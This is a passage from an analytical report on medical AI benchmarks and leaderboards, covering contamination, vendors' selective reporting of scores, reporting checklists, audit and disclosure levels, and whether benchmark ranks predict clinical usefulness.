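However, this last test compares the twelve models with each other, so it can't detect a question that all of them trained on. The study also lacks a baseline for questions that the models can't have seen. The paper mentions a control with newly written questions, but the new questions it describes test the judge, not the models. If models could also reconstruct a quarter of brand-new questions from their options, the 26.8% wouldn't be evidence of contamination.

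The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these models don't reproduce exam questions word for word. It can't rule out that they learned answers from paraphrases or online discussions, or that contamination raised all their scores by a similar amount.

Hiding the answer options had a larger effect in the study, lowering the models' average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, though this drop has little to do with contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. But some exam questions can't be answered as intended without the options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a type of molar. The drop therefore overstates how much the models depend on the options as hints.

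Removing the answer options from an old multiple-choice test is a cheap way to make it more informative. Qwen 3.5 9B scored higher than GPT-OSS 20B with options (83.3% to 77.4%), but lower without them (46.5% to 49.9%). A maintainer would first have to remove the questions that depend on their options, then pay for a judge to grade the written answers.

For the longer term, Nananukul and Kejriwal propose that medical benchmarks have a "refresh cycle". The maintainers would keep some questions private, release new ones on a dated schedule and report separate scores for questions published after a model's training data ends. The separate scores are the most convincing part, because a model can't have trained on a question that nobody had yet written. But clinicians would have to keep writing and checking questions. Each release should also keep some old questions, so that readers can tell a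 better model from an easier test.

### Who pays and who chooses the models

Running exam questions costs very little. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to put all 3,076 questions to twelve models, $19 to run most of them again without options, and $105 for the judge. Clinical leaderboards also need people to write cases, powerful computers to run open-weight models, and staff who can handle patient data. The Harvard Medical School team describes BRIDGE as non-profit and asks for donations to keep it going.

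Other boards depend on organisations with an interest in the market. MedHELM is a collaboration between Stanford, Microsoft and other partners, and its newer code is in a repository under PacificAI's name. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Cortico states on its leaderboard that it makes clinical software. None of this shows that the results are biased, and in the MedHELM paper an OpenAI model only tied for first place with one from DeepSeek. But readers should be able to see who pays, who can veto a result and whether the owner's products are in the table.

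The choice of models affects a ranking even when nobody intends to favour a particular model. The newest closed model named on BRIDGE's July page is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, while the open-weight models in its table include Gemma 4. Gemma's first place therefore doesn't show that it beats the best closed models of 2026. Cost or the rules for sharing patient data may explain why those models are missing. A list of models that the team considered but didn't test would help readers more than a general statement about limited resources.

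### Testing in private and publishing the best result

A company can improve its rank by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that a few large companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard based on users' votes. It also reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4.

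LMArena, which ran the board, disputed parts of the paper. It said that any company could submit models for testing, and that the process wasn't unfair just because one company chose to submit more than another.

However, equal access doesn't remove the statistical advantage of testing many variants. If 27 variants are equally good, the top scorer will land about two standard errors above its true level on average. On MedArena, where clinicians vote, the leading model's standard error was about 20 points. The top scorer among 27 equally good variants would therefore gain about 40 points by luck alone, more than the 25-point gap between first and second place.

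When a company tries several variants of a model and chooses one, the board should test that variant again with new votes or questions and publish only the second score. It should also publish the number of variants each company tried. BRIDGE is vulnerable to a similar problem because developers can run its open cases as often as they like before submitting a file. For ARISE's board, the main thing to check in the submission agreement is whether a vendor can withdraw a result after seeing it.

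Companies can also be selective after a board has published its results. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in the NOHARM study chose its tool more often than all other outside AI chatbots combined, which is a measure of popularity, not safety. Eight days later, AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that it had placed first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. In October, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) compared Doximity with the leading general models instead. All three claims can be true, but a buyer needs the full table to compare the products.

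### OpenEvidence's perfect score

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new model, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. According to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

These percentages mean that Claude missed two questions, Gemini five and GPT six. Darwin missed none, so an exact paired test is easy to calculate. The p-values for Darwin against Claude, Gemini and GPT are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.03, and none is significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons. The result shows that Darwin is very good at these questions, but not that it is better than its competitors.

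The number 660 also needs an explanation, since the full MedQA test set has 1,273 questions, some of them faulty. If OpenEvidence removed the faulty ones, a perfect score is plausible, but it isn't comparable with scores on the full set. If it chose the 660 at random, a perfect score would suggest luck or contamination. The same applies to *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA*, in which Kang and Dulout (2026) tested their company's product on 500 questions sampled from the public set.

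An outsider can download MedQA and check its answer key, but checking Darwin's 100% score also requires the list of 660 questions and either Darwin's answers or access to the model. OpenEvidence gives access only on application, mainly to partner institutions and academic researchers (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*), so most of its users can't use Darwin. The company released three other models to clinicians on the same day but published scores only for Darwin (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models*).

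OpenEvidence warns that these benchmarks test a model on its own, whereas its tools are meant to support a doctor. The warning is reasonable, but it is somewhat at odds with the headline, as is the company's earlier complaint that common medical benchmarks are contaminated.

### Medscape's scores

On 29 November 2026 Medscape announced that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on NOHARM v2 and 85.0% on HealthBench Professional. It compared these results with what it called the three highest published scores from competitors. OpenEvidence had reported higher ones in September:

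| Benchmark | Medscape's Clarus | Highest competitor in Medscape's announcement | OpenEvidence's Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | 88.6% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 85.0% | 69.2% | 82.7% |

Including OpenEvidence's model, Darwin, would cut Medscape's lead on HealthBench Professional from 15.8 points to 2.3. Medscape may have left Darwin out because OpenEvidence ran the test itself, but a figure in Medscape's press release is open to the same objection. The two companies may also have used different versions of NOHARM.

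The 15.8-point lead may also reflect a difference in scoring, because some HealthBench Professional scores include a penalty for long answers and others don't. Comparing an unadjusted score with an adjusted one could create a large gap between equally good models. An outsider would need to know whether Medscape applied the adjustment, which judge model it used and whether the competitors' scores came from the same procedure.

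The NOHARM score should be easier to verify, because ARISE runs a public board for that benchmark. A buyer can look there for a row listing Clarus at 88.6%. If there isn't one, the buyer should ask Medscape who ran the test and on which cases. The buyer should also ask whether Clarus is the complete product doctors use, since the announcement says Medscape tested its "underlying AI models".

Maintainers can make these checks easier by keeping vendors' own figures out of the main ranking until someone outside the vendor has run the model. Until then, they can list the figures separately, with a link to the announcement and the name of whoever ran the test.

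## What a leaderboard must publish so that others can check it

A buyer can learn from a link to a press release who made a claim, but not whether it is right. An outsider needs other material to check the claim, and how much depends on the kind of check.

| Check | What has to be public | After the provider retires a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Each model's answer to each item, the grades, the answer key or rubric, and the code that grades and ranks | Still possible if someone kept the answers |
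| Re-running | The items, prompts, exact model version, host, settings and testing software | Impossible, even with perfect records |
| Replication | The exact claim, how the team chose or wrote its items, and the grading rules | Possible for claims about methods or kinds of model, but not for claims about the retired model |

Stored answers remain useful after a model is retired. If BRIDGE published Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, outsiders could investigate its odd MTS score themselves. People can also rescore stored answers with a corrected answer key or a new judge.

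Providers also retire the models used as judges, and MedHELM has already lost one of its three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published table can still be recomputed from the stored grades, but the original jury can't grade new models. An open-weight judge avoids this problem. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes software for testing judge models, includes one, Google's Gemma 4 31B.

### Checklists for single studies

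Medical journals already have checklists for research on language models. The broadest is TRIPOD-LLM, which appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Its 19 main items and 50 sub-items cover a whole paper, from title to discussion. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to 23 studies and found that many left out details of the model set-up and prompts, and that few reported sharing code or taking other steps towards reproducibility.

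MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower, covering how a team chose, accessed and prompted a model, and whether the model could have seen the test data. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 studies, all from journals in the top tenth of their specialty, against the first version of the checklist.

| MI-CLEAR-LLM item | Studies that reported it |
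|---|---|
| 1. Model name | 159 (100%) |
| Model version | 154 (96.9%) |
| Manufacturer | 146 (91.8%) |
| Date when the training data end | 86 (54.1%) |
| Whether the model could use the web | 10 (6.3%) |
| Date of the queries | 81 (50.9%) |
| 2. How the team handled random variation in answers | 24 (15.1%) |
| 3. Exact wording of the prompts | 78 (49.1%) |
| 4. Whether each question had its own chat session | 54 (34.0%) |
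| Whether questions went in together or one after another | 55 (34.6%) |
| 5. How the team developed its prompts | 74 (46.5%) |
| Why it chose that wording | 25 (15.7%) |
| 6. Whether test data overlapped with training or prompt development | 21 (13.2%) |
| Web addresses of test data found online | 43 of 76 (56.6%) |

The median study reported six of the 14 checklist items. All 159 studies were published before the checklist, so the figures reflect what researchers usually reported at the time rather than a failure to comply with it.

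The 96.9% for model version probably includes many papers that wrote only "GPT-4". Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, looked for the exact version in 246 radiology studies and found it in 68 (27.6%). They found the date of access in 35.8% and the full prompts in 41.1%. The two reviews covered different papers, but such a large gap most likely comes from different definitions of "version". Only the stricter definition, which requires the exact version, is useful for a leaderboard.

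Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after TRIPOD-LLM's release. Reporting didn't improve, and the share of studies that reported their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence of whether checklists work, because the later group only runs to December 2024 and many of its experiments must have ended before the checklist existed.

*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) updates MI-CLEAR-LLM, which was mainly for chat products, to cover APIs and local models as well. Its items include the commit hash, the type of graphics processor, the temperature, the number of attempts and prompts that a reader can copy and paste. It's a good basis for a leaderboard's records, but it omits the inference engine, the precision, the judge model, the raw answers, refusals and cost.

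### MedCheck's review of 56 benchmarks

MedCheck is a checklist for benchmarks rather than studies. It has 46 criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and a benchmark gets 0 on a criterion if its public documents don't mention the subject. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used it to score 56 medical benchmarks. GPT-4o drafted the scores, and three researchers checked and corrected them. The researchers divided the benchmarks among themselves, except for five that all three scored. They agreed well on those five (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

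The benchmarks earned about 75% of the available points for design and for data, 66% for documentation and governance, 52% for technical implementation and 49% for evidence that the test is valid.

The 52% score for technical implementation covers eight criteria, only one of which is reproducibility. Three others concern whether the benchmark tests a model's reasoning, its robustness to altered inputs and its ability to express uncertainty. Going by the percentages in the paper's appendix, those three average about 0.4 points out of 2, so the remaining five, including reproducibility, must average about 1.4. The low overall score therefore comes mostly from tests that the benchmarks lack, and their instructions for repeating a run may be fairly good.

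Other results are more worrying for anyone who runs a leaderboard:

- 57% of the benchmarks reported results from a single run. Another 30% gave averages over several runs but no statistical test.
- 80% had no clear plan for maintenance, and 63% had no public channel for feedback.
- 39% had no stated licence, which leaves a checker unsure whether copying the data is legal.

At least some of the code or data was public for 55 of the 56 benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues had already excluded benchmarks without public code or data. Their paper is also inconsistent in places. They report in the main text that 88% of benchmarks fail to address contamination, but in the appendix that 45% don't address it and 48% address it only partly.

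A benchmark's good MedCheck score doesn't make a leaderboard row checkable. A worked example in the MedCheck paper, evidently MedQA, gets full marks for technical reproducibility, but that doesn't help anyone check OpenEvidence's perfect score on 660 MedQA questions.

### What changes when the table keeps growing

A paper can report most of these items once, but leaderboard maintainers have to report some of them again for every row.

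A leaderboard must report for each model whether the test data are independent of its training data. A model from 2024 can't have trained on questions that first appeared in 2025, but a model from 2026 can, so a single statement made at launch soon becomes wrong. A study may run all its queries within one fortnight, whereas a leaderboard needs to give the date of each row's run and of its latest grading. MI-CLEAR-LLM also covers how a team developed its prompts. A leaderboard team usually wrote its prompts before most of the listed models existed, so readers need to know which models it tried them on.

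MedCheck has a criterion for peer review, but reviewers see only the first version of the table. Its criterion for updates and version control comes closest to what a leaderboard needs, though a benchmark can get full marks for a clear plan without recording which software version produced each score.

Readers of a leaderboard need to know whether the vendor or the maintainer ran the model, how many variants the vendor tried, when the row first appeared and which corrections have changed it. These facts matter only on a leaderboard, and neither MI-CLEAR-LLM nor MedCheck covers them. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) is a newer consensus list, but it too is for reporting studies.

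Wolfrath and colleagues suggest that publishers add a structured field for the model version and query date, so that software can find papers whose models are about to be retired. A leaderboard could do the same by adding a column for each.

### A sample record for one row

The record below is invented. It describes an open-weight model that a leaderboard's team ran on its own server. The model answered each of 500 questions three times.

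| Field | Sample entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | ExampleMed 30B, commit 4e1b7c… | Nobody knows which files to download |
| Access route | Local copy | Readers may take the score for that of a chat product |
| Provider | The board's own server | One row may mix several hosts |
| Date | Run 3–5 November 2026, graded 6 November | Nobody can connect an odd score to a server fault or an update |
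| Inference engine | vLLM 0.14.0 on one Nvidia H100 | A hospital with another engine can't explain its different score |
| Precision | 16-bit | A hospital may install a 4-bit copy and expect the same result |
| Settings | Temperature 0.6, high reasoning effort, limit of 16,000 tokens, every default written out | A gain from longer reasoning looks like a better model |
| Prompt file | Version 3, with its hash | A change in wording between rows goes unnoticed |
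| Test set | Release 2.1, with a list of the 500 item numbers | Scores on different questions look comparable |
| Grader | The judge's commit hash, grading prompt version 2 and its hash | A stricter judge looks like a worse model |
| Number of runs | 3 | Readers can't tell a steady score from a lucky one |
| Raw outputs | A file with all 1,500 answers | Nobody can dispute a grade |
| Failures and refusals | 7 answers cut off, 3 refusals, 2 server errors, all scored as zero | A broken connection looks like poor medical knowledge |
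| Cost | $52 to run, $96 to grade | A checker can't budget for a repeat |

Providers of closed models usually keep the engine and precision secret. The leaderboard should then list them as "not disclosed", since a blank could also mean that somebody forgot to enter them.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, kept a record almost this complete. They ran 28 model configurations on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2026. Fifteen were ordinary language models and 13 were "decision models", which pick from a list of options instead of writing text. All requests went through OpenRouter, with one fixed provider for each model and no fallback to others. The team saved the model name it requested and the name returned, along with times, charges, errors and every retry.

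A leaderboard must publish its retry rule so that readers know whether a score includes retries. In one evaluation, the team repeated requests up to ten times if the response was cut off, in the wrong format or missing, but never repeated a valid wrong answer. GLM-5, an open-weight model, scored 89.71% on first attempts and 94.97% after retries, a difference of 67 questions. Its lead over the best decision model, Luna Decisions, was 0.8 percentage points on first attempts and 5.9 after retries. Both scores are legitimate, and which one is relevant to a hospital depends on whether its software retries failed requests.

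An automatic count of refusals from the logs can also be wrong. Luna Decisions refused two questions, but the refusals were returned as "HTTP 502", a code that normally means a server fault. A program that sorted failures by code would have counted them as network errors.

A leaderboard also needs to state what its cost figures include. Freyer and colleagues' main figures include only the cost of the final attempt at each question, so a model that often fails can look cheaper than it is.

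The team published the selected answer and grade for every question, together with its code, but kept the raw logs private. An outsider can therefore recompute every accuracy figure but can't check whether the software read each answer correctly. Nananukul and Kejriwal's public archive for their contamination study also includes the model name, settings, time and cost of every request.

Software can create such records automatically. The software in *JudgeArena* saves the versions of the code and its dependencies, the exact command, every setting including defaults, and hashes of the judge's prompts. A record of the defaults would have revealed Ollama's repetition penalty. The paper overstates the value of these records when it describes them as enough to reconstruct any evaluation, because hardware also matters and a provider can retire a closed judge.

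Benchmarks in other fields of AI also omit information needed to check their results. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reports an average disclosure score of 0.38 out of 1 for tests of AI agents, against 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the twelve papers disclosed its costs. None fully specified its testing software, mainly because they identified software packages by labels whose contents can change, as a model alias can.

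### Leaked questions, patient data and the price of logging

Maintainers have good reasons not to publish everything. One is that an answer may repeat parts of the question. For example, a model that summarises a discharge letter may copy out the patient's age, rare diagnosis and dates of admission.

Chen and colleagues argue that privacy and openness support each other, because a team can publish clinical data only if it carefully removes identifying details. This is true of data that a hospital is willing to release, but it doesn't help others check MedHELM's 14 private benchmarks.

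A leaderboard that keeps the key to a multiple-choice test secret can publish each model's answers or its grades for each question, but not both, because together they can reveal the key. If a model chose C and got a point, the answer is C. A model with 90% accuracy reveals 90% of the key, and the mistakes of other models narrow down the rest.

For private items, publishing grades is usually the safer choice. A table of grades, with a random number in place of each item's name, lets an outsider recompute the ranks, run paired tests and draw bootstrap samples, but it doesn't contain enough information to dispute a grade.

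Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storage. Freyer and colleagues made 69,318 requests, and at a generous 10 kilobytes each, the whole log would take up about 0.7 gigabytes. The main expense is paying people to check clinical outputs for identifying details. A small team can reduce it by first publishing full outputs for open benchmarks, where no patient is at risk.

### Sealed archives, hashes and auditors

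A team that can't publish its test now may be able to publish it later. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam whose tasks stay sealed until the results are out. The organisers would then release the tasks, the scoring scripts and the testing software, plus a list of each entry's version, settings, failures and exclusions. Outsiders could use these to check the results, but the next exam would need new tasks. This works for medical leaderboards when clinicians have written the cases for the purpose, but real patient records may have to stay sealed permanently.

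Maintainers can still commit to the contents of a sealed file in advance by publishing its hash. The file might hold the questions, the answer key and the analysis plan. If an auditor later opens the file and computes the same hash, nobody has changed it since the hash was published. The file should include some random text, because otherwise people can guess short contents by hashing each possibility, which for a single answer letter from A to D takes at most four tries.

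Publishing a hash on the first day would have helped even a study as careful as Freyer and colleagues'. They wrote down their basic statistical methods before collecting data but, as they openly state, chose eleven of the decision models and the final set of comparisons after seeing some results. Readers could have used the hash to confirm which parts came first. A hash can't show, though, that the questions are good or that the team ran the models honestly.

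Someone outside the team has to check the results. An auditor could work inside the hospital that owns the data, compare a random sample of answers with their grades, and re-run part of the test on an open-weight model without sending data elsewhere. The sample need not be huge. If an auditor checks 100 random grades and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Errors at that rate could account for a one-point gap between two models, but probably not a ten-point gap.

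The auditor also needs some independence. A vendor with a model on the leaderboard should not be the only one paying for the audit, and the contract should let the auditor publish a bad result.

Leaderboards can also restrict changes to published results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's general Open LLM Leaderboard made every submitted model's results public and unchangeable to discourage selective reporting. By the time it closed, it had tested 4,576 models with public software. All were open-weight, which made this much easier than it would be with closed models. A medical leaderboard also has to correct faulty answer keys, so it should freeze each release and put corrections in the next one.

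### Reference models that never change

The open-weight model that a board re-runs at every release, to check for changes in its software, can serve as a reference model if the maintainers store its files and never update them. It also helps them to trace the cause of a change:

1. Compare its answers with those from the last release, question by question.
2. If the score has moved, have the current grader mark the old answers again. If their score moves too, the grader or the key has changed.
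3. If it doesn't, look for a change in the prompts, the inference engine or the code that reads the answers.

Maintainers first need to know how much the score varies by chance between runs. Suppose two runs with unchanged software give different grades on 25 of 1,273 questions. If gains and losses are equally likely, the standard deviation of the net change is √25, or 5 questions. A shift of more than two standard deviations, about 10 questions or 0.8 percentage points, then suggests that something in the pipeline has changed.

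One reference model isn't enough. A board that used only Qwen3 4B would have missed the extra prompt marker that lowered the DeepSeek model's score in Ollama. Two or three models from different families, including at least one reasoning model, would catch more problems.

Running a reference model takes modest compute, since it can run on a subset of the benchmarks. Its results can't reveal changes on a closed provider's servers, so the board still needs its fixed set of repeat questions for closed models.

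### Three levels of disclosure

No published standard sets levels of disclosure for medical leaderboards. The three levels below are this report's own, based on the checklists and on the failures described in earlier sections.

| Level | What the board publishes | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The exact version of every model and grader, access route, provider, run date, settings, prompt templates, test-set version, number of runs, number of failures, the score on every benchmark and numbered releases | Identify what the board tested and recompute the ranks |
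| Good | All of that, plus every answer and grade on open items, the code, the grading prompts, the engine and precision where known, and the cost | Dispute a grade, and re-run the open items while the models last |
| Full | All of that, plus hashes of the private files, an outside audit of them, archived copies of open weights, and reference models at every release | Rely on more than the board's word for private scores, and see when the pipeline changed |

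A board with a secret answer key would publish either answers or grades at the good level, and let the auditor see both.

MedHELM and Medmarks are both unusually open, so comparing them against the levels is a fair test of whether the levels are realistic. The comparison is based on the MedHELM paper and user guide, and the Medmarks paper.

| Requirement | MedHELM | Medmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model versions (minimum) | Six of nine rows | Not for names such as "GPT-5.1", which have no date |
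| Access route and provider (minimum) | Yes, in the run entries | Yes, but two models' results mix two APIs |
| Settings (minimum) | Yes, with temperature 0 throughout | Yes, following each maker's advice |
| Graders (minimum) | Three named judges | Named judges, but the paper contradicts itself about one benchmark |
| Numbered releases (minimum) | Yes, and old ones stay available | Partly, with version 0.1 and a later, larger suite |
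| Items that outsiders can run (good) | 16 openly, 7 on application, 14 not at all | All 30 benchmarks |
| Cost (good) | Yes, as an upper limit for the whole suite | Yes, per question |

Neither Medmarks nor MedHELM fully meets the minimum, although both already meet some of the harder requirements. Medmarks is easier to re-run because all its data are open. MedHELM has a better record of its history, but nobody can check its private scores without an outside audit.

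Both report model versions incompletely, although versions are among the easiest things to publish. MedHELM's team could probably fill in the three versions missing from its table if it kept its run files.

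## Using a ranking in a hospital or policy decision

A hospital can use complete records to check how a leaderboard ranked models, but not to determine what it can safely do with the ranking. The hospital might use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, choose one model or declare a model safe enough for patients, and each of these decisions needs different evidence.

### Shortlist, choice and safety

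| Decision | Question | Evidence needed besides the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up a shortlist | Which models are worth testing? | Scores on the most similar tasks, and confirmation that the hospital can use the models |
| Choose one model | Which does this hospital's task best? | A paired test on the hospital's own cases, through the route staff will use |
| Declare it safe enough | How often will it make a dangerous error? | A limit set in advance, and a test large enough to show that the model stays under it |

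Mistakes in a shortlist are fairly minor. Including a weak model wastes some testing time, and leaving out a good one does little harm if others on the list are nearly as good. Choosing one model is harder because the candidates usually have similar leaderboard scores, so their order may be due to chance or to performance on tasks the hospital doesn't need done.

A ranking can't show that a model is safe. If every model on a leaderboard made a dangerous error in a tenth of cases, one would still rank first. On another leaderboard, the top five might all be safe enough, and the hospital could choose the cheapest.

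The acceptable error rate depends on how the model's output is used. On the NOHARM safety benchmark, the best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases. That might be tolerable if a specialist checks every line, but not if the advice goes straight to patients. Wu and colleagues also tested a control that always recommended doing nothing, and it had more potential for harm than any of the models, because these patients needed care. A hospital should therefore also measure how often its current process goes wrong, so that it can compare the model with the alternative.

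NOHARM isn't built for purchasing rules such as "below 3% on NOHARM." Wu and colleagues warn that its harm rates are not real-world event rates. Its main score weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, and the team chose those weights because they kept the ranking stable. The weights are sensible for ranking models, but they don't show how many mild harms a hospital should accept to avoid a severe one.

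Judge models have a similar weakness. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different judges' absolute scores had an agreement of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although each judge was consistent with itself. Suppose one judge gives two models 4.5 and 4.0, and another gives them 3.0 and 2.5. Both rank the models in the same order, but with a pass mark of 3.5, the first passes both models and the second fails both. Before a hospital uses a judge's scores for a safety limit, it has to compare them with clinicians' scores on the same answers.

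### Do benchmark scores predict clinical performance?

In *Questioning Our Questions*, a paper from a workshop on biomedical language processing, Kim and Yoon (2025) compared benchmark scores with results from clinical studies. They found 168 papers from January 2023 to early January 2025 that tested at least three language models on a clinical task. These papers contained 702 results for 85 models. Kim and Yoon then collected the same models' scores on MedQA and 14 other benchmarks, and measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking in the clinical studies.

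MedQA scores had the strongest correlation with performance on the clinical task, with a Spearman correlation of 0.59. The paper also gives Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret because it counts pairs of models. MedQA's tau of 0.52 means that, ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

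The match depended heavily on the task:

| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Spearman correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order (from tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

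A hospital that wants help with paperwork would therefore learn little from MedQA, at least on this evidence.

Most of the clinical results that Kim and Yoon describe as "real-world" came from written cases, quizzes and board exams, and 66% were multiple-choice. This makes MedQA look more useful than it is, because its correlation was 0.76 with tests based on board exams but 0.54 with those based on clinical vignettes, which are closer to practice.

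The data have other weaknesses:

- About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the model's other scores. When they hid some known scores to test this method, its estimates were off by about two points on average.
- Many papers didn't name the exact version of a closed model. Kim and Yoon assumed that it was the newest one available a few months before the paper's submission or publication.
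- The average task had only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the result for any one task is very rough.

MedQA's lead over the other benchmarks was also small. GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, had a correlation of 0.54, and a programming test had 0.52. Much of MedQA's predictive value may therefore come from measuring a model's general ability. That helps to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two leading models.

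In the first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' MedQA scores and their measures of safety and completeness. MedQA scores correlated only with "restraint", a model's tendency to avoid care of doubtful value (r = 0.51). Safety correlated more strongly with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (r = 0.61), but more than 60% of the variation in safety remained unexplained.

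*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests ten models at three levels, using 1,536 items that physicians wrote from Chinese-language materials. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, from 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised cases, and from 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. The models' ranking changed between levels. On the real-world cases, models were good at identifying relevant patient facts (0.770 on average) but poor at matching them to evidence (0.165) and at making recommendations (0.160).

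Part of the drop may come from stricter marking, since a recommendation can be reasonable without matching the rubric. The automated grader also agreed less with physicians on the use of evidence. But all ten models scored within about two points of each other on guideline knowledge, so those scores could hardly have predicted how the models ranked on the harder cases.

### What people do with the answers

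Even a test on realistic cases leaves out the person who reads the answer. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to work out what condition a patient had and what to do about it. They changed one condition at a time to see where the accuracy went:

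| Situation | Correct condition |
|---|---|
| The model answers a complete prompt written by doctors | 95% |
| The model answers a single message written by a user | 83% |
| The model answers after a conversation with a user | 64% |
| The user decides, with the model's help | 34% |

The people who had a model's help did no better than those without it.

A better benchmark could reproduce the first two drops, 31 points in total, by using patients' own messages and conversations. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to what users did with the answers, which only a study with users can measure. The exact split is uncertain because the figures come from a single trial and the last 30 points are what remained after the first two drops, so they include the effect of any other difference between the trial and the tests.

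Professionals also don't use everything a model can offer. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, some with ordinary references and some with GPT-5.4. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but many physicians hardly used it. If they had added every suggestion the model gave them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own plans. A hospital might therefore gain more from training staff to use the second-ranked model than from buying the top-ranked one.

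Users' opinions can't replace this kind of study. Raman and colleagues describe another trial, in which health workers liked notes written with a model's help and reconsidered their diagnoses, but got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. Clinicians voting on a board like MedArena could favour a model whose answers they enjoy reading, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

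Raman and colleagues suggest that each benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard", a short form recording who wrote the items, whether the items contain all the necessary information, whether the task involves a conversation, and who makes the final decision. A hospital would compare these answers with its own plans and give most weight to the benchmark that matches them best. This is a good way to draw up a shortlist, but it depends on the hospital knowing how its staff will use the model.

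### When the tested models are out of date

Vendors can answer almost any bad result by pointing out that newer models have come out since, and this is often a fair objection. Kim and Yoon's search ended in January 2025, so readers can learn almost nothing about reasoning models from their data, and a correlation that depends on the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may not hold for the models of late 2026.

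Rerunning a test on current models can show whether they still fail it, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models scored high on medical image questions without seeing the images, and sometimes confidently described images they hadn't been given. If a newer model scores higher on those questions, it may have become better at reading scans or at guessing from the text. To find out which, the tester has to run it both with and without the images.

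The scoring also has to stay the same for results to be comparable over time. In NOHARM's first version, the best model made a severely harmful error in about 8.7% of cases. In the July 2026 version, seven months later, the best general model did so in 8.9%. These figures aren't comparable, because the rate for the control that does nothing rose from about 29% to 37%. The control's behavior was the same in both versions, so the scoring must have changed. To measure whether models have improved, old and new ones need to be graded together, and the 2026 version includes some older models for this purpose.

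A useful rerun of a leaderboard uses the original questions, prompts and grader, includes at least one of the original models as a reference, and publishes the new answers.

### What is known about AI discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and what still needs to be done. Writing one takes time, and several groups have tested language models on this task.

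The most useful study for a hospital is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch academic hospital. In April 2025, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by a model inside the hospital's record system, without knowing which was which. Both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. But the reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%).

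A leaderboard based on the total score would have shown a tie and hidden the rejections. With only nine rejections out of 292, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%.

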